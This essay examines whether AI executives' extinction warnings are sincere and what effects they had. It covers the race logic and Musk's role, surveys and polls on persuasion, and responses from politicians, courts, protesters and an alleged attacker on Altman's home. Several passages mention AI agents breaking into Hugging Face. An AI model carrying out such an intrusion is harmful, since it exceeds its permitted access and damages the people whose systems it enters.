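The usual answer, which Amodei has given and Coxon heard from many colleagues at Anthropic, is that a careful developer should lead because otherwise a less careful one would. Seymour sums up this argument in Jacobin as "The risk is the justification." If it is right, people who believe in the danger have a reason to build AI, so building it isn't evidence that they are insincere.

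Whether it is right depends on how much an extra competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one a 10% chance.

1. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%.
2. If it joins and has an even chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 15%, halfway between 20% and 10%.
3. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the figures become 25% and 15%. The average is 20% again, and joining has achieved nothing.

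If hurrying adds more than 5 points, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by joining. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Any competitor can also claim to be the careful one, and several have. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't build advanced AI first. Amodei, who had led what Alexander calls a pro-safety faction at OpenAI, left and co-founded Anthropic. Musk then started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Each new company added to the race its founders worried about. As early as January 2016, Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world.

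The hypocrisy argument is a stronger criticism of the executives' judgement than of their honesty. People easily convince themselves that the world needs them to do what they already want to do. An executive could sincerely but wrongly believe that his company is the safest.

### Musk as warner and builder

Musk had been warning about AI for about a year when he began planning OpenAI with Altman. In a November 2015 email, he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", as Field reported in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He offered to give the project as much time as was useful, even if Tesla and SpaceX suffered. OpenAI says he gave it less than $45 million (Fortune, 2024).

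Much of Musk's fear was about who would control AI. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news. But when OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a business in 2017, Musk said he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected that to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever objected that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

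Musk left OpenAI's board after deciding that the company couldn't compete with Google. In 2023 he signed the pause letter, and four months later he announced xAI. According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned that he needed to take an active part in building AI to keep it from becoming dangerous, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". That November, weeks after xAI introduced Grok, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Musk posted that "something scared Ilya" (Fortune, 2023), raising an alarm about a competitor's product while promoting his own.

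Elon Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the court didn't decide whether Altman had deceived him. PC Gamer concluded from the documents that Musk had been sincere about OpenAI's non-profit mission, at least at first. But in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Musk already suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

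Musk's fear was probably real. He expressed it in private for years, and it cost him money. But he seems to have been most afraid of AI that other people controlled, and each time he lost influence over a project he looked for another he could run. One would expect this from someone both frightened and competitive, so founding xAI isn't good evidence that he never believed his warnings.

### How could anyone tell?

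A warning can be sincere and also help the company, so showing that a company benefited doesn't show that its chief executive was lying. Better evidence would come from cases in which acting on the belief would reduce the company's profits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access. If either company delayed a finished model because of what evaluators found, and lost customers to a rival as a result, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. The sceptics would have a better case if both companies kept warning but never gave up anything valuable. Comparing the dates of executives' warnings with those of incidents and funding rounds could also show whether they warn more when their models do something alarming or when they need money.

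Internal documents could settle more, particularly any in which executives discuss how a warning will affect sales. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's emails public, but Anthropic has made no comparable disclosure. What companies tell investors in private matters too, though it can be hard to interpret. In its 2018 terms for investors, which came out at the trial, OpenAI advised them to think of their money as something like a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI was giving investors an unusually frank warning, but it was also telling them that it might build something powerful enough to make money obsolete.

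## Do the warnings change what people think?

People usually say they are somewhat more worried after reading an article, watching a video or hearing a talk about AI causing human extinction. There is much less evidence that it matters who gives the warning. In one set of tests, citing Musk, Altman and Amodei did little to persuade conservatives. After nearly three weeks of warnings in September 2026, Americans were no more likely than in March to expect AI to do them more harm than good in daily life.

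### Famous names or a real incident

The most relevant evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that tests messages for clients. In its dial tests, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see their reaction to each line. Engagious now runs these sessions online, and one group can include people from different parts of the country.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The plan was to start with problems people already worried about, move on to catastrophic risks and then argue for regulation.

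The script Engagious used in July gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that talk of future dangers no longer came across as fearmongering.

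This was not a controlled experiment. The July groups all heard one version and the August groups all heard the other, and Engagious had changed more than the names. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the August groups more receptive. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so outsiders can't check what "sizable" means.

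Engagious doesn't say who commissioned the tests, and no sponsor appears to have come forward. The client probably wanted a message in favour of regulation, because the firm recommends which order to present the arguments for safety rules in and calls the opposing script's arguments weak.

Distrust of AI companies probably doesn't explain why the conservatives were unmoved, since Republicans tend to trust those companies more than Democrats do. The conservatives may have wanted to hear about something that had already happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly advises campaigners to talk about nearer harms rather than extinction, and points to civil rights, climate and gun rights as issues that campaigns pushed up the political agenda. The Engagious result is a little different, because the August script still included catastrophe but gave people a recent event that made it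 easier to believe in.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

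The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the middle person's answer, so it rose 20 points when that answer moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

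| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. They hadn't started from lower estimates, so the most likely explanation is that the arguments were new to them. But the fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

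The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. 93% of the audience already agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

There was no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The numbers therefore can't be used to predict how the general public would react, though none of this makes them wrong. Soares also doesn't run an AI company, so the event tested the effect of an hour of argument rather than an executive's warning.

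### What happens when people read a warning?

In one of several studies of brief warnings, the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one news article or video each. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Nobody saw an unrelated article for comparison, so some people may have given a higher number the second time because they had guessed what the study was about. The group didn't check how long the effect lasted.

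Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely if their views had changed as if they hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was about 37.

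The result closest to the executives' warnings was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also asked whether people might lose control of AI, and couldn't tell whether the articles had changed the answers. (They used different questions before and after on both control and safety testing, so the shift on safety testing may partly reflect the questions. The question about society was the same both times.)

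A randomised study with a control group can rule out most of these problems. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran one with 1,200 Americans. The control group read nothing about the risk, and the others read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI catastrophe.

The fearful article did the most to raise readers' ratings of existential risk. Of its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone might explain the results.

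This is still the best evidence that reading a warning can make people think the danger is greater. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also used random assignment, but they mainly tested whether extinction stories distract people from other harms.

Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked or had trained in machine learning and gave each of them one of four passages at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

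The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario produced much the same response as the *WIRED* article. Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI and may be defensive about them.

The survey was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per passage. If a researcher compared only the final answers of two groups that size, the difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to be detected in four studies out of five. For the statement about overstated risks, that is a full point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed a modest effect. The ten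 experts at Harvard hardly changed their answers either, but a group that small adds little evidence.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

To learn whether the speaker matters, researchers would have to keep the wording the same and change only who says it. No published experiment appears to have done this with an extinction warning from an executive, a scientist and a former employee. Studies of how to talk about AI tend to vary the message instead. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which involved 8,255 Americans, covered metaphors, values and ways of framing the issue.

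The closest evidence comes from a comparison of news outlets. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans one news item and asked them, before and after, to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. AI moved up the list, or appeared on it for the first time, for 52% of those who read *The Economist* and about 30% of those who saw Fox News. More than 80% of the *Economist* group trusted the outlet at least somewhat, compared with about 58% of the Fox News group.

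The groups saw different stories with different people in them, so the 22-point gap may have had nothing to do with trust in the outlet. And with 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points. Trust in the outlet doesn't easily explain the changes in people's estimates of the chance of extinction either. The average estimate rose by about 8 points after both *The Economist* article and the Fox News video. It rose by 11 points after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but by about 4 after another *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. Unless that difference was chance, something besides the outlet's reputation must have mattered.

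Field's survey has the same problem. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing, perhaps because he is a respected scientist or because his argument was better.

Who gives the warning may matter, since people can be more persuasive when they argue against their own interest, as in the 1966 experiment by Walster and colleagues.

Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone, because Altman and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. One group could read it under Altman's name, another under Hinton's and a third with no name, while a fourth read something unrelated. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a fairly small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation). Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

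### Before and after September 2026

Experiments show how a warning can affect people who have agreed to read it. September 2026 was a test of how warnings affect people in ordinary life, where most see a headline or a clip and may not pay attention. The best way to look for a change is to compare answers to a poll question asked in the same words before and after Coxon resigned.

The clearest example is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, this had risen to 55% (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In late September, after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay, it was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll).

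That small fall could easily be chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026), and September's was 3.5. The margin for the difference between the two polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 4.8 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Quinnipiac's figures make a surge of alarm about AI in daily life unlikely, and all the measured increase came before March.

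But the question isn't about extinction, and someone who decided in September that AI might kill everyone within ten years could still expect it to be useful until then. Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure to compare with September's 73% on the more relevant question of whether AI could threaten human survival.

Other pollsters have repeated questions as well:

| Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
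|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February to March 2026), 39% (June to July 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (early poll), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |

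The figures from Pew Research Center (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center stop before September, so they can't show how the warnings affected opinion that month. They do show that opinion was fairly steady before then. Pew's figure has hardly changed since 2023, though concern has kept rising among adults under 30.

YouGov's question is the only one of the four about extinction. YouGov found 46% concerned in its early poll of 20,810 adults, and MarketingProfs reported the 36% from late 2024. So concern fell by about ten points while Musk was still giving a 10% or 20% chance of disaster. Repeating a warning evidently doesn't guarantee that more people will worry. Altman's warnings had become milder by then, which may have helped to calm people. YouGov later reported that concern had risen again after March 2025, more than a year before Coxon's resignation.

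### Why different polls don't make a trend

Filling the gaps with other polls could be misleading. A chart combining the 27% that Jain reported in June with Quinnipiac's 73% from September would make fear seem to have nearly tripled, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions' wording.

Similar-sounding questions can produce very different results. Gallup also asks whether AI does more harm than good, but it lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. In 2026, 52% chose that answer and 39% chose more harm. The 14-point gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 53% is not evidence of a rise over time, because the polls offered different answers.

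Earlier questions in a survey can also affect how people answer later ones. Our World in Data says comparable data on public opinion of AI over long periods are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment.

### What a rise would and wouldn't prove

Even if Quinnipiac had found 65% in September, comparing that with its previous poll would have shown only the total change in opinion, not how much Coxon's thread had contributed. Many people would have credited Coxon anyway. But the polls were six months apart, and in that time AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI company employees had called for ways to slow development, and opposition to data centres had grown. Amodei's essay also came out four days after Coxon's thread.

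In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. During that period, ChatGPT spread quickly, OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI leaders and researchers signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Any of these could have contributed to the rise, and so could people's own experience of using chatbots.

A flat result is also ambiguous, because the total would stay the same if a tenth of the public became more frightened in September and another tenth became less so. Interviewing the same people again would reveal this. Annenberg has done so once, with 1,241 Americans, in the spring and summer of 2026. On average, their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, but opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, so their views could change within months.

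A third round of those interviews could show who became more worried after September, particularly if Annenberg added a question about extinction and asked which warnings people had heard. People who had heard of Coxon would probably have been following AI news already, so it would be useful to compare how much their views changed with how much everyone else's did. Even that comparison could mislead if the two groups' views were already moving in different directions.

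## How have politicians, courts and protesters used the warnings?

Politicians have mostly used the warnings to support positions they already held. One group of plaintiffs has sued AI companies because their leaders backed a slowdown, and another has sued because the companies haven't stopped developing AI. About 300 people joined a London march that its organisers called the largest ever on AI safety. In spring 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on Altman's home. OpenAI and its critics each blamed the other's rhetoric, though the public evidence doesn't show that any particular warning led to the attack.

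### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The announcement came five days before Coxon's resignation, though The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* lists the bill among the quick reactions to it.

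Sen. Bernie Sanders based his case for banning artificial superintelligence partly on what AI executives had said. In his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that the companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". The release also lists Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, and similar commitments that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. Such promises are more useful to a legislator than a p(doom) estimate, because outsiders have some chance of checking whether a company kept them. But these promises were conditional, and the companies can reply that the conditions haven't been met.

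The bill may cover more than superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of disempowering humanity. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to greatly exceed human abilities. Under the bill, a company could therefore break the law by building AGI, well before it built anything Bostrom would call superintelligent.

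Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the business.

Cappelletti (2026) reported on 23 September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for it, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

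Other Democrats asked for new rules. Axios reported that by the day after Coxon's thread, Senator Chris Murphy was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed a push for an AI kill switch. Lichtenberg reported that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

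### Ted Cruz's two reactions

Alarm from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was more surprising. He chairs the Senate committee that handles much technology policy and has long argued that the United States must beat China in AI. After a 2025 hearing with Altman, he told Fox News Digital that losing the race would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

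Cruz got one of his numbers from Musk. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Cruz told the hosts of the talk show *The View* about his March 2025 interview with Musk. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* says that Cruz had asked about "killer robots annihilating humanity" and that Musk had replied, "20% likely. Maybe 10%." Musk apparently also gave a timeline of five to ten years, which he hadn't done on Joe Rogan's podcast a few weeks before that interview. He then said that the glass was 80% to 90% full. The article's headline includes only the 20% figure.

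The Next Web credits the phrase "scary as hell" to Politico. According to Axios, Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and thought guardrails were needed.

Two weeks later he sounded much more suspicious. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), he complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Rent-seeking means using political influence to gain money or an advantage without producing anything more. He was making the regulatory capture argument as a politician with some power over the regulations.

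Cruz's statements are compatible, since he may think both that the danger is real and that large companies are trying to profit from it. He was also working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered the bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

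Some of his Republican colleagues were more dismissive. Senator Rick Scott of Florida told Raw Story that when he was governor, businesses often asked him for regulation because they wanted less competition. He added that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family", which repeats the hypocrisy argument. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products. He opposed slowing down because China wasn't, but wanted the companies' engineers to concentrate on safety.

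### Trump, the Pentagon and David Sacks

President Trump rejected the warnings completely. On 10 September, as he was leaving Dallas, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). What worried him was losing to China, and he put the American lead at about a year. (SmarterArticles dates the exchange to 11 September, the day Business Standard published its report.)

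Three days later, while in Ireland, Trump said "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 14 September, in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media site, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "robots will be marching into our cities" (Salon, 2026, *Hoax*). Coxon had warned about AI that improves itself and can hack anything, so Trump was mocking a claim that Coxon hadn't made.

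In another post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax in that post, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. But if regulation could bankrupt the companies, leaders who supported it would be arguing against their own interest, which would be a reason to take them more seriously. Scott assumed instead that regulation would protect big companies. Both men treated the request for rules as suspicious, though they made conflicting assumptions about what the rules would do.

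By the end of the month, Trump had settled on what he called "tremendous self-regulation". He used the phrase after meeting AI executives on 29 September, the day of the voluntary deal at the White House (Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026)).

The Pentagon's rejection of the warning came from one official's remarks at a defence industry conference, not a formal assessment. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop. He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and the government could reduce the harm, according to The Next Web, which cited a Bloomberg report. He wasn't a neutral judge of Anthropic, because the department was fighting the company in court over limits on the military use of its models. Michael said the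 department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

David Sacks had criticised the executives months earlier, when he was still the White House's chief AI adviser. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," he said on the *All-In* podcast. Axios linked his comment to the executives' remarks about jobs and social disruption, not to warnings of extinction.

After Coxon resigned, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic's planned share offering must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. He could have called for a pause without believing them, because investors would want to know whether a company's staff think its product could kill everyone, even if the staff are wrong. Anthropic still filed to go public on 26 October, Fortune reported.

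### Did the leaders illegally agree to slow down?

Six days after Amodei published his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. They complain that this leaves them paying for worse AI than competition would have given them.

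Under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, people who bring this kind of claim generally have to prove three things:

1. The companies made an agreement, and didn't just reach the same decision separately.
2. The agreement unreasonably restrained competition.
3. The plaintiffs suffered as a result, for example by paying more or getting a worse product.

The first could be the hardest. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario", but sharing an opinion is different from agreeing to act together. Altman's one firm promise was to let outside evaluators in, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can build, and Musk and Hassabis promised even less. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs can't proceed just by showing that competitors behaved alike and asserting that they conspired. The subscribers will probably need evidence of private discussions, or of companies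 delaying models because they expected their rivals to do the same. But making the statements in public doesn't protect the companies, because competitors can reach an illegal agreement through public announcements.

The leaders' sincerity would matter much less in an antitrust case than it does in the public debate. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Executives who secretly agreed to hold back their models might get a similar answer, even if they truly believed they were preventing human extinction.

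Companies have broad protection when they ask the government to act, even if the law they want would reduce competition. This could cover much of what Amodei wrote, since he wanted governments to help. He had also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Amodei's request could help either side, because it suggests he knew an agreement might be illegal but didn't think the companies had one yet. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

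### Can the warnings help stop AI development?

On 12 November, non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

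California's main law of this kind covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs usually have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so fear of extinction wouldn't be enough. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement if it had to spend staff time and other resources responding to what a company did. The non-profits would then have to persuade a judge that building frontier AI is unfair or breaks some other law, and that an order to stop is a suitable remedy.

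The leaders' words could help with part of this. Courts usually let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and a judge deciding whether a practice is unfair may weigh its harms against its benefits. It would be awkward for Anthropic to call the danger imaginary when Amodei has warned of it. But a court can accept that he said something without accepting that it is true, and a bare percentage like his 25% proves little. His September prediction about a swarm of AI agents might be more useful to the non-profits because it describes a nearer and more specific harm than extinction, though he said only that it might happen.

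The companies can point out that the same executives predict enormous benefits, and can argue that legislators should decide the future of AI. California judges sometimes decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to set complicated economic policy, and deciding whether an entire industry may continue its research looks like such a case.

Both cases were at an early stage in early December, and neither court appears to have ruled on the main claims by then. The subscribers see the executives' support for a slowdown as a commitment that the companies are acting on together, while the non-profits are asking a judge to impose a stop because they don't think those companies will stop by themselves.

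### Three hundred people in London

On 28 February 2026, two campaign groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, led about 300 people through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. According to SmarterArticles, PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that every protest the group holds is bigger than the last.

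SmarterArticles contrasts the march with the 53% of Americans who told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. The march drew 300 people, or about one for every 30,000 Londoners. But the poll was of Americans, and people in Britain might have answered differently. The march also took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, so its turnout can't support the article's claim that "nothing happened" after the September warnings.

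The small turnout at marches fits the low priority that voters give AI, but it doesn't show that people were lying to the pollsters. Marching is harder than answering a poll. It takes up most of a Saturday, and people have to hear about the march and live near enough to go. They are also more likely to go if they think one more marcher could make a difference.

Americans have organised against AI when they had something nearby to oppose. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Lichtenberg. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer. These campaigns seem to be mostly about local effects rather than extinction. Residents fighting a data centre can attend a planning meeting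 and change its decision, while people who fear extinction have to influence several companies and at least two governments.

### The attack on Altman's home

Police accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home in spring 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that prosecutors charged him over the incendiary device, and that police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, which suggested he was worried about AI and existential threats. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of a health insurer.

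The charges against him are unproven, but if these reports are right, fear of AI was probably part of his motive. They don't show where that fear came from. He could have got it from Altman, campaigners, novels or his own reading about AI, and nothing in Gizmodo's account connects him to a particular speech or post. Two days after the attack, a gunshot was reported near Altman's home. Police released the first suspects and were still investigating when Gizmodo published its article. No motive was known, so it would be wrong to count this as a second attack by someone afraid of AI.

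Chris Lehane of OpenAI told *The San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas does "have consequences". He described doomers as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and said that OpenAI needed to explain much better how AI would benefit everyone.

Gizmodo replied that the executives had themselves been the doomers, "at least when it was convenient". The article quotes Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and mentions that he signed the extinction statement. It argues that people who hear this from a powerful man can either dismiss him as unserious or believe him, in which case they must ask what they can do about it.

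This is a fair answer to Lehane if he meant that talking about extinction is irresponsible in itself, because his own chief executive had done so for years. But neither this nor Lehane's remarks are evidence that anyone's words led to the attack. Tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters that AI will probably destroy humanity, and almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief alone can't explain the violence. Saying that a technology might kill everyone is also different from saying that people should attack those who build it. Altman and many of the campaigners Lehane calls doomers have said the first, while the remark about "Luigi'ing" executives is an example of the second.
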